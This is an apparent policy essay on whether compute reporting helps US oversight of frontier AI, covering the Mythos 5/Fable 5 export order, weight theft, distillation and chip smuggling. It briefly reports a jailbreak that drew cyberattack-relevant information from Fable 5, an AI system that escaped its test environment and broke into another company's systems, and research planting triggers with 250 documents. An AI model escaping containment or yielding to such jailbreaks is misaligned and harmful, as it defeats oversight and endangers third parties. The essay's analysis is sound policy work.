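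Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, weakens the link further. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, and the two performed about equally well. CNAS writes that many people believe DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, either by training on o1's outputs or through informal conversations. An American startup could also use distillation, and its own training run might stay far below any reporting threshold because much of the computing went into the stronger model. Officials relying on compute reports would then find the company that trained the original model but miss the startup that imitated it.

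A single training total also poorly describes how developers now use compute. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to favor the attempts that succeeded. Producing the attempts takes many operations, and whoever writes a reporting rule must decide whether they count as training. Suppose a developer uses 8×10^25 operations for initial training and 4×10^25 to produce attempts. The run exceeds 10^26 operations only if both count. The developer can also spread the attempts over several sites, because the chips producing them need to exchange less data than in initial training.

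Compute used when a model runs is even harder to capture in a training report. A model performs roughly two operations per active weight for each token, or fragment of a word, that it produces. A model with 200 billion active weights needs about 4×10^11 operations per token, so a 500-token answer takes 2×10^14. If the model first reasons for 50,000 tokens, it uses about a hundred times as many operations. The extra reasoning may let it solve a problem that it would otherwise get wrong, but doesn't change the training total.

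CNAS replies that reaching the frontier still takes exponentially more compute, even as matching older capabilities takes less. The owner of the largest cluster can also adopt efficient algorithms, and has more chips for the experiments that lead to the next improvement. If two companies use the same methods and one has ten times the compute, better methods alone do not close the gap. Models also need chips to reason at length, which makes a large cluster more valuable after training too.

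This reply is persuasive about large clusters but less so about training thresholds. A company's total computing power is still a good sign of whether it can lead, but the number of operations in one training run is an increasingly poor guide to what the resulting system can do. Bills such as Warner's Secure AI Act avoid that problem by defining frontier models by capability instead of compute. The identity of the likely leaders is also what officials already know best, which weakens the case for reporting. Many of those companies have signed the White House accord.

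### The export order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The license order Anthropic received in June 2026 raises the questions of what information officials used and whether a compute report would have contained it.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and went to a limited group of users, while Fable 5 was open to the public, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to get information from it that could help in a cyberattack, and told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on an unrelated call with White House officials, and then discussed it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials, according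 to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

At about 1 p.m. the next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. Lutnick's letter with the license requirement arrived at 5:21 p.m. Export law can treat giving a foreign national access inside the United States as an export, and Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

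The Commerce Department later let organizations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

Those involved disagree about why the government acted. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details. It said the technique it had reviewed amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which other public models could also do. David Sacks, a White House adviser, replied that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Kessler attributed the decision to the government's own evaluation of the risks and denied that it came from a phone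 call.

The government was also concerned about who was using the models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had wanted emergency controls even before Fable 5's launch. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) relays a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence there was, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

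All these accounts involve some combination of what the model could do, how well its safeguards worked and who could use it. The 2024 proposed rule would have covered these unevenly:

- **The model's existence.** Its training run very likely exceeded 10^26 operations, so BIS would probably have known about it long before April. But the government knew about Mythos by then anyway, because Anthropic had consulted security agencies on its release.
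- **Test results.** BIS could have asked for Anthropic's own results. The government had already helped to test Fable 5's safeguards, so it had some of this information at first hand.
- **The jailbreak.** Amazon found it after the launch. The next quarterly notice was due on July 15, more than a month after Lutnick's letter, and detailed answers would have come later still.
- **The users.** The rule's list of topics did not include a model's customers. BIS could have added a question about them, but it would have been a question about access to a model rather than about compute.

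A compute report would therefore not have supplied the information that prompted the order. Quick reporting of jailbreaks might have, and Michael's system is supposed to collect those reports. Earlier notice of the model might not have changed much. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the June 9 launch several times and that officials had not objected. The lack of an agreed procedure for judging a model seems to have been a bigger problem for officials than a lack of warning.

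Congress also lacked information. On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans, including Rep. Jay Obernolte, asked Lutnick which tests supported the order and whether other public models had the same capability. The questions in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) did not mention clusters or the size of the training run. Obernolte had opposed Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to collect reports, but he wanted the facts behind this order.

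The episode may yet strengthen the case for a legal duty to report. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that the order could discourage companies from being open with the government about their models. If companies do become less open, officials will learn less from voluntary disclosure and have more need for mandatory reporting.

### Monitoring AI that improves AI

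Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had reached outside users by the time the government acted, but a developer may use some of its most capable systems internally for months before releasing them, or never release them. Bello (2026) notes in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot* that the most capable models are often unreleased.

Knowing where the strongest models are matters most if developers use them to build better ones. A model that writes code, runs experiments and proposes improvements could speed up its developer's research even if it had no outside customers. Testing before release would come too late to warn the government of the acceleration, and public tracking of data centers would not reveal it.

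Reps. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, have introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. In his office's announcement, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Whitesides says Washington is "essentially flying blind" on how fast companies are handing AI research over to AI. The sponsors cite a system that escaped its test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's systems, which no federal agency had anticipated. They also present the bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development.

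The bill would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can carry out AI research on their own, and to test for this ability before models' release. It would let federal evaluators ask developers for internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work the company completes without human review. These figures would come through the testing agreements that companies already have with the government. The bill's three listed duties do not include reporting clusters or training runs.

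In a related proposal, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls for companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from members of both parties, would go further by letting CAISI limit how fast developers' models gain capabilities or the inputs used to develop them, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*. If CAISI chose to limit compute, it would have to know how much each company was using and for what.

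Data on computing power could reveal changes that other sources miss, but only if companies break it down by use. A developer with a million H100s might move 200,000 of them from serving customers to running copies of its model that do AI research. If each copy needs 32 chips, the developer could run 6,250 copies, each working on several tasks at once. The sites, their electricity use and their total computing power may look the same. A report in the form that Biden ordered in 2023 would not change, but one that separated serving customers, training and internal research would show the shift in the next quarter.

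A breakdown like this is harder to verify than a count of chips. Belfield describes one way to check how chips are used, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips and treats a late answer as a sign that the chip may be working on an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is busy but not what it is computing, and a chip running an AI system that does research is as busy as one answering a customer. Officials would have to rely on the company's own account of the split or send inspectors to examine its internal records, and such inspections would be far more intrusive than the reporting Biden ordered.

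## The argument that reporting would reveal theft of model weights

Advocates of compute reporting also argue that it would help the government detect Chinese theft of American models. This argument builds on China hawks' existing belief that China steals American technology. Detecting theft also matters for export controls, which are meant to keep China from training frontier models and achieve much less if China can copy a finished one.

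### Why a rival would want the weights

Training a frontier model takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of compute, data and engineering, but the resulting weights are a computer file that costs almost nothing to copy. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, a successful theft could erase years of technological advantage. The thief could also remove the model's safeguards, many of which are in the weights, and distribute an unrestricted version.

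In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a congressional commission on China, Lohn (2026) says that China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently. Lohn, who leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, thinks this is changing because the best models now give their users an advantage in hacking. Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected partners, so China would have to steal the model to find out what it can do. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of newly discovered software flaws, which would help an attacker even without the model.

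Lohn nevertheless calls China's incentives mixed. American companies are racing to build the most capable systems, while Chinese companies try to spread cheap models that are good enough for most uses. Beijing blocks American AI services, and as of April 2026 it had not bought the American AI chips that Washington had recently cleared for sale. It may also worry about hidden behavior in foreign models, since researchers have used just 250 documents to plant triggers in a model. Theft is still possible, because a government that would never let its citizens use an American model might want a copy for its hackers.

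### What is documented and what is asserted

For *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists, including laboratory researchers and former intelligence operatives. They concluded that all the frontier laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated," meaning penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. In an earlier investigation, laboratory insiders had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. Harris and Harris do not name the insiders or the models, so readers cannot check the claim.

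The public record supports a narrower account:

- In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) recalls.
- A Chinese hacking group sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, and Chinese state-backed hackers obtained a cryptographic key from Microsoft that opened customers' cloud data. Harris and Harris cite both cases.
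- A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained information about its technology, according to the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*.
- In April 2026 an unauthorized group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Using a model in this way is different from copying its weights.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Lohn's list of the ways China acquires American AI includes no case either. This is weak evidence that no theft has occurred, because a company may not notice that someone has copied a file, and a government that finds out may keep it secret. But an advocate who tells a legislator that China regularly steals weights is relying on anonymous sources. It is safer to say that Chinese spies have targeted the laboratories and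 that the laboratories' defenses probably could not stop them.

### How well the laboratories protect their weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, defines five security levels by the attackers each can stop. SL1 stops amateurs, and SL2 stops most professional hackers looking for easy targets. SL3 can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by the leading cyber powers, and SL5 could plausibly stop most of their top-priority operations.

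Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company met SL3. By May 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* placed the frontier companies at roughly SL3, with a few stronger measures. Anthropic, for example, allows only approved programs to run on some systems and limits how fast data can leave its network. When *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* came out in 2025, Anthropic's security standard covered criminals, corporate spies, employees and untargeted hacking by states. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard to protect its weights from a state specifically trying to steal them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that the best current practices do not reach SL5.

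If these ratings are right, the laboratories could probably keep out a criminal gang but not a Chinese intelligence service that had made their weights a priority. But the ratings are outside estimates, and no federal rule requires a company to tell the government how well it protects its weights. A former OpenAI researcher gave Harris and Harris a guess about why security lags. The researcher thinks OpenAI's leaders know that China has probably penetrated the company but expect a minor penalty at most, whereas slowing down to improve security could make them lose the race.

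### What a report would show during a theft

A company's answers to the security questions in the 2024 proposed rule would have described its defenses at the time. The answers could not have shown model weights being copied out of its network. Copying the weights also takes almost no computing power, so a theft would not change the reported size of a cluster or a training run.

*Example: a theft in July*

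Suppose a developer has a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, so the file is one terabyte. The developer keeps one copy at its own site, where data can leave the machines that hold the weights at no more than 10 megabits per second, so copying the file out would take more than nine days. It keeps a second copy at a rented site with no such limit. Copying that file out over a connection of one gigabit per second could take a little over two hours.

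| Event | Quarterly report | Incident notice | Inspection | Company's own monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 31: the developer answers BIS's questions | Shows that the rented site has no limit | Nothing | Could test whether the limit at the other site works | Normal traffic |
| June 20: a spy obtains a contractor's password | Nothing | Nothing | Could find that a password alone is enough to log in | Might flag a login from an unusual place |
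| July 10: the spy copies the weights from the rented site | Nothing | Nothing, because no one has noticed | Nothing, unless inspectors are watching the traffic that night | Could raise an alarm while the file is leaving |
| July 15: the next quarterly notice is due | New training plans, but no theft | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, if the company missed the alarm |
| August 20: an analyst finds the transfer in old logs | Nothing until the next detailed answers, around December 1 | Tells the government within days | Could help establish what left and through whose account | Shows the theft, 41 days late |

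Only the company's own monitoring could have caught the copying in time to stop it. The incident notice comes too late for that, but it would let the FBI open an investigation, other developers check whether they employ the same contractor, and network defenders prepare for attacks that use the stolen model. If no one looks through the old logs, the government won't learn of the theft from any report or notice.

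An incident notice is also easier to defend than a quarterly report, because a company files a notice only when something has gone wrong. Anthropic (2026) counts the unauthorized copying of weights as a "critical safety incident" in the policy framework it published in June. Lohn notes that laws in California and New York already require incident reporting in general terms, and suggests that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) might be able to order AI developers to report breaches without a new law. The precedent is the Transportation Security Administration's cybersecurity directives for pipelines and railways, which the agency maintained under both Biden and Trump.

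### What reports could do before a theft

The first entry in the example is the most useful. Forty days before the theft, the developer told BIS that its rented site had no limit on outgoing data. An official who understood the answer could have urged the company to add a limit or move the weights. Advocates can therefore make the weaker claim that reports would reveal poor security before a theft and show counterintelligence officers which companies to help first.

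Suppose the FBI can send one team to help one developer this quarter. Developer A has the strongest model and is close to SL4. Developer B has a slightly weaker model and has barely reached SL2. Without reports, the FBI would probably send the team to A, which is better known. Reports would lead it to choose B instead, where a spy would be much more likely to succeed and would steal a model almost as strong.

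The companies need such help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments have. Some improvements, such as securing the hardware supply chain, would also take years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for data centers that could plausibly resist the most capable states. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) proposes a national effort to reach that level of security.

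The government could offer this help without requiring reports. Officials would still learn about a developer's weaknesses, because the developer would have to explain them to get help. But the developer with the worst security may also be the least willing to ask. If the former OpenAI researcher's guess is right, some companies would rather not draw attention to the subject.

Mandatory reports have a similar weakness, because each company would be assessing its own security. It might describe a policy that its staff ignore, or not know that a control has stopped working. An inspector could check, and government hackers could try to break in, but both would be much more intrusive than a questionnaire. Reports about weights would also omit much of what spies want, including algorithmic insights, the knowledge of how to train a model well. RAND has extended its security levels to these insights,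 which are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across many people and documents.

Lohn would go beyond reporting and set mandatory cybersecurity standards for companies large enough to afford them. Lohn also argues that Congress should require assurances that developers can protect their technology before giving them energy, financing or regulatory relief, so that the benefits do not go to China. A hawk might accept that condition more easily than a stand-alone duty to report, because the company gets something in return and the condition protects an American investment. Officials would still need to know how each company protects its weights, so they would request much the same information as the proposed rule would require.

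### Whether the reports would themselves be a target

Sastry and colleagues see an espionage risk in any government file of compute data, and the risk is greater when the file describes defenses. If a Chinese hacker stole the file, the entry that leads the FBI to Developer B would lead the hacker there too. The government has lost sensitive files before. Lohn lists the theft of personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, among China's past operations.

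Officials could reduce the danger by collecting less. The locations of the largest sites are already public, but a description of their defenses would help a thief. The government could keep only a security level for each site on a classified network and leave the detailed answers at the company, where inspectors could read them. A spy who stole the government's file would then learn which site was weak but not how to get in. However, officials would have to visit the company to learn what was wrong.

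The risk added by the file also depends on what China already knows. Harris and Harris argue that China may at times have a better idea of OpenAI's advances than the US government does. If so, the file would add less risk, because a spy inside a laboratory can already see its defenses. Someone who doubts their claim has more reason to worry about the file, but also less reason to think that theft is common enough to require reports. The objection is most serious for a legislator who thinks the laboratories are still mostly secure and the government is not.

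### Distillation leaves its traces elsewhere

Much of the leakage that officials have reported involves no stolen weights. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying the abilities of American models through distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies say that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy for developing AI.

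The companies reach the models through proxy services known as "transfer stations," which hide where a request comes from. They also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. If an American company blocks one route, their software switches to another. The advisory is imprecise in places. It includes GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, though OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August. But OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations earlier in 2026, and Google has made them too.

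None of this would appear in a compute report. Suppose a Chinese company extracts 10 billion tokens from a model with 200 billion active weights. At about 4×10^11 operations per token, the American developer's chips perform 4×10^21 operations. That is 1/25,000 of the 10^26 operations that made a training run reportable. A cluster at the 2024 threshold, running at 40 percent utilization, could do the work in 100 seconds.

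The traces are in the developer's usage logs. The agencies advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately hit their maximum usage, subscriptions used far more heavily than their price would suggest, and traffic on the scale of a large business. Even the logs would not reveal a Chinese company that buys records of other people's conversations with a model, because they would show only ordinary customers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this much harder to stop than direct distillation.

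Distillation seems to matter a great deal to China hawks in Congress. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. They cited an American developer's finding that Z.AI's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If Chinese companies can get that close without stealing weights, a legislator may wonder why the government should start by asking for reports about weights.

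Advocates can reply that theft and distillation are different dangers. Distillation works only on models that the copier can query, so it is of little use against one that a developer keeps for its own staff. It also produces an imitation, and the copier has to repeat the process for each new model. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, argued in an April memo that distilled models may not hold up as companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios. A thief who has the weights has the model itself and can keep running it even if detection improves.

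This reply preserves the case for protecting weights, but it does not make compute reports any better at revealing distillation. Chhabra (2025) is the head of national security at Anthropic, one of the main victims of distillation. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Pete Ricketts, Chhabra complained that Chinese laboratories use distillation to make up for their lack of chips. The testimony recommended stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, limits on remote access to both chips and models, and voluntary standards agreed with allies. None of these would require an American developer to report its computing power.

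### The Schiff–Banks bill on sharing threat information

Sen. Jim Banks, a China hawk from Indiana, proposed a different remedy on July 23, 2026, when he and Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act with two House members. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) quotes Banks as saying that "Communist China is working every day to steal our technology."

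American AI companies worry that sharing information with competitors could violate antitrust law. The bill would exempt them when they share information in good faith, solely to prevent, investigate or reduce an AI security risk. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the release of a high-risk model if they first give written notice. The attorney general could ask a court to stop any company that abused the exemption. The bill is based on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which has given companies similar protection for a decade.

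*Example: 900 accounts*

A Chinese developer uses proxies to buy 300 subscriptions from each of three American companies. Each company sees 300 new accounts reach their limits on the first day and assumes it has gained a busy corporate customer. When the three compare their records, they find the same network addresses and nearly identical prompts. They close all 900 accounts on the same afternoon, before the software can switch from one company to another.

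The September advisory recommends this kind of comparison because the Chinese companies spread their requests across providers to avoid detection. A compute report could not replace the comparison. The bill also burdens American companies less than reporting would, since it permits them to share information but does not require them to tell the government anything. That may help explain why its cosponsors include Rep. Jay Obernolte, who objected to Biden's reporting requirement. Google, the America First Policy Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety have endorsed the bill.

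But because sharing is optional, a developer that discovered a theft of its weights could still keep the theft secret from its competitors. The companies would also be sharing information about attackers, not about their own weaknesses. Developer B could warn everyone about a suspicious proxy service without mentioning that its rented site has no limit on outgoing data, and the FBI would still not know to go to that site first.

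## The argument that reporting would reveal chip smuggling

Unlike copying model weights, smuggling a chip to China removes it from the place where its buyer was supposed to use it. Advocates of compute reporting think the government could find missing chips by subtracting the number that owners report from the number that vendors sold in the United States, then investigating the difference.

China hawks already think smuggling matters. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, Elizabeth Warren said she had yet to meet an American, whatever their view of AI regulation, who wanted China's military to use American AI technology (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). It is less clear whether reports from American owners would reveal much of the smuggling.

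### How controlled chips reach China

In one smuggling route, an American front company buys servers as if for customers at home, then relabels them or falsifies the shipping papers and sends them abroad. In late 2025 the Justice Department shut down a network that allegedly sent tens of millions of dollars' worth of H100 and H200 chips to China this way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Hao Global, a Texas company in the network, pleaded guilty to smuggling, as did its owner.

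Under the Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, according to a joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026). The dollar total is alleged, and the statement does not break it down by where the chips were first sold.

Chips can also reach China through data centers abroad. A company in Southeast Asia can import chips lawfully, install them, and ship some to China after the inspectors leave. Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through distributors, server makers and cloud companies, so it may never deal with the final user. Tom's Hardware relays an accusation that DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centers to pass audits before sending the chips onward.

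Smaller quantities move through ordinary trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in documents, so the true numbers are almost certainly higher.

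### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion into Malaysia and Indonesia, according to customs data that Bloomberg analyzed and Thairath Online summarized. More than half were Blackwell chips. Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba and other customers, and American rules at the time allowed Chinese companies to rent chips outside China.

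American officials noticed that Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its known data centers seemed able to hold. When Nvidia's staff visited the sites, they saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Crypto News Navigator. If the customs figures are right, more than 60,000 others were somewhere else, possibly in storage or at sites the staff did not see. The gap justified an investigation but did not prove smuggling.

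The Commerce Department had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. That month BIS agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, but the joint statement of November 2026 announced no charges. Public records do not establish that Megaspeed illegally diverted chips to China, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Congress Over Megaspeed Probe* (2026).

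The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offenses over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role, and are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Some American officials suspect Huang of ties to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies.

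The matter became a scandal in November 2026 because of reports that she had had a relationship with Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. He resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12. On December 1 he told two House committees in a prepared statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Rep. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat who attended the 11-hour interview, said Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China (Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

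Two days later, Huang repeated the admission in public to Sen. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He was speaking about smuggling in general, and still maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

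Reports from American cluster owners would not have helped here, because Megaspeed is a foreign company that ran its data centers abroad. Officials had also suspected Megaspeed for about a year before Nvidia cut it off, and Bloomberg found that it then imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. Nvidia says the government never formally told it to stop selling. Meeks and Scott are asking what officials did with the information they already had. Meeks wants to know why officials did not share their concerns with Nvidia, and Scott has told the Commerce Department to preserve its records.

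### How many chips smugglers have moved

An early study, IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, described smuggling as limited but likely to grow. Later estimates are much higher, though their ranges are very wide.

In a 2025 working paper, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist used public evidence and a probabilistic model to estimate that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025). Their evidence included 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Listings that gave stock figures averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS (2025) calls these data patchy and likely unreliable. For example, two sellers may advertise the same stock, or a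 seller may advertise chips it doesn't have.

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated, with 90 percent confidence, that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, or about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, close to the bottom of the range. Anything above that depends on assumptions about how much smuggling goes undetected.

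Epoch AI puts the documented quantity at roughly a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself, which implies that this supply was about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. At the median estimate of 660,000, smuggled chips would make up about 35 percent of China's total. At the top of the range, they would make up more than half. Even a 35 percent share would be a serious failure of export controls.

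Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also compares two countries' trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling, though customs offices can also classify or value the same shipment differently. This estimate also relies on subtraction, and it required no new reports from American companies.

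### How the subtraction would work

For a given year, an official would calculate:

unexplained chips = chips sold in the United States − chips owners report − chips lawfully exported, scrapped or still in storage

The rule proposed in 2024 would not have supplied these figures. It did not require vendors to report their sales, and officials would have had to convert any figure for a cluster's total computing power into a chip count, which is difficult when the cluster contains several kinds of chip.

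*Example: 5,000 chips among 300,000*

In a hypothetical year, vendors sell 1,000,000 chips in the United States. Owners report 700,000 of them in clusters above a threshold of 100,000 chips, roughly the threshold Biden set. Of the 300,000 unreported chips, 295,000 are in smaller lawful clusters whose owners have no duty to report. A front company has bought the other 5,000 and shipped them to China. Those 5,000 would have cost about $170 million at the average price of Megaspeed's imports, about $34,000 a chip.

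The official finds 300,000 unexplained chips, of which 1.7 percent were smuggled. The subtraction gives no sign of the smuggling, because the official would find the same gap if the front company had never existed and a few universities had bought 5,000 more chips.

Ordinary errors can also be larger than the smuggled lot. If buyers take a month on average to install their chips, about 83,000 chips will be waiting to be installed when the buyers file their reports. Epoch AI makes a similar calculation for the whole world by assigning chips to known owners and counting the remainder as "Other." In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from "Other," which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. This error was larger than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled to China through 2025.

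### A lower threshold or a register of every chip

A lower threshold would shrink the unexplained remainder but require more owners to report. Suppose five owners hold the 700,000 chips in the largest clusters, eight others have 20,000 chips each, 40 have 2,500 each, and 700 laboratories and small companies have 50 each.

| Rule | Lawful owners who report | Unexplained chips | Smuggled share of those chips |
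|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of 100,000 chips or more | 5 | 300,000 | 1.7% |
| Clusters of 10,000 or more | 13 | 140,000 | 3.6% |
| Clusters of 1,000 or more | 53 | 40,000 | 12.5% |
| Register of every chip | 753 | 5,000 | 100% |

At a threshold of 1,000 chips, the front company would have to report its 5,000 chips if it really had them in one cluster. If it filed nothing, an official with the vendors' customer lists could see that it had bought 5,000 chips and ask where they were. The company might answer that it had divided them among six sites, each below the threshold.

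A register would remove that excuse. It would record each chip's serial number and owner, and the owner would have to update the entry when selling or scrapping the chip. The register would therefore cover resales, which vendors usually do not see. If a chip turned up in Shenzhen, investigators could look up its last registered owner.

The drawback is that 753 owners would have to file instead of five. BIS's estimate for the 2024 rule implied 333 hours a year for each company, and at that rate the 753 owners would spend about 251,000 hours a year. Listing serial numbers should take far less time than answering questions about model training, but even a laboratory with a few dozen chips would need someone to keep the list current. A legislator who accepts reporting for five large technology companies may well object to requiring it of a university physics department.

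Officials could get much of the benefit from vendors' reports alone. If Nvidia, the server makers and the distributors listed every customer that had bought at least 1,000 chips, BIS would have 54 names to check in this example, including the front company. Running 5,000 H100s takes about 7 megawatts, including cooling, so a new company with a rented office and no power contract would stand out. Smugglers could respond by buying 500 chips through each of ten shell companies or by buying used chips, and a register would work better than vendor lists against those tactics.

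### Chips sold abroad and false reports

None of these domestic rules would cover a chip first sold to a foreign company. Megaspeed's imports would not appear among chips sold in the United States or among chips reported by American owners, so subtracting one total from the other would not reveal them. Those imports were also worth far more than the Hao Global network's alleged shipments. If only a fifth of smuggled chips were first sold in the United States, for instance, a perfect domestic register would miss the other four-fifths.

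The 2024 rule would have covered American companies' foreign branches, but that would help little, because a smuggler abroad doesn't need to use one. A register that tracked every American-designed chip worldwide could cover foreign owners too, but only if the United States made registration a condition of sale, which would be an export control.

A front company could also falsely report that its 5,000 chips are in a rented hall in Nevada, which would reduce the unexplained remainder to zero. Advocates can answer that investigators could then inspect the hall. Prosecutors might find it easier to prove that the chips are not there than to prove who arranged a shipment through three countries.

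That requires someone to visit the hall. If BIS inspected a random tenth of registered owners each year, it would have a 10 percent chance of visiting the front company that year, which could close before the visit. BIS could improve its odds by prioritizing new companies with many chips and little electricity. Either way, reports would create more work for BIS's investigators before they caught anyone.

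### The Chip Security Act and the hawks' other measures

China hawks have mostly preferred to track chips that leave the country. Sen. Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Rep. Bill Huizenga of Michigan, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Rep. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, is a cosponsor. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version of the bill in March 2026.

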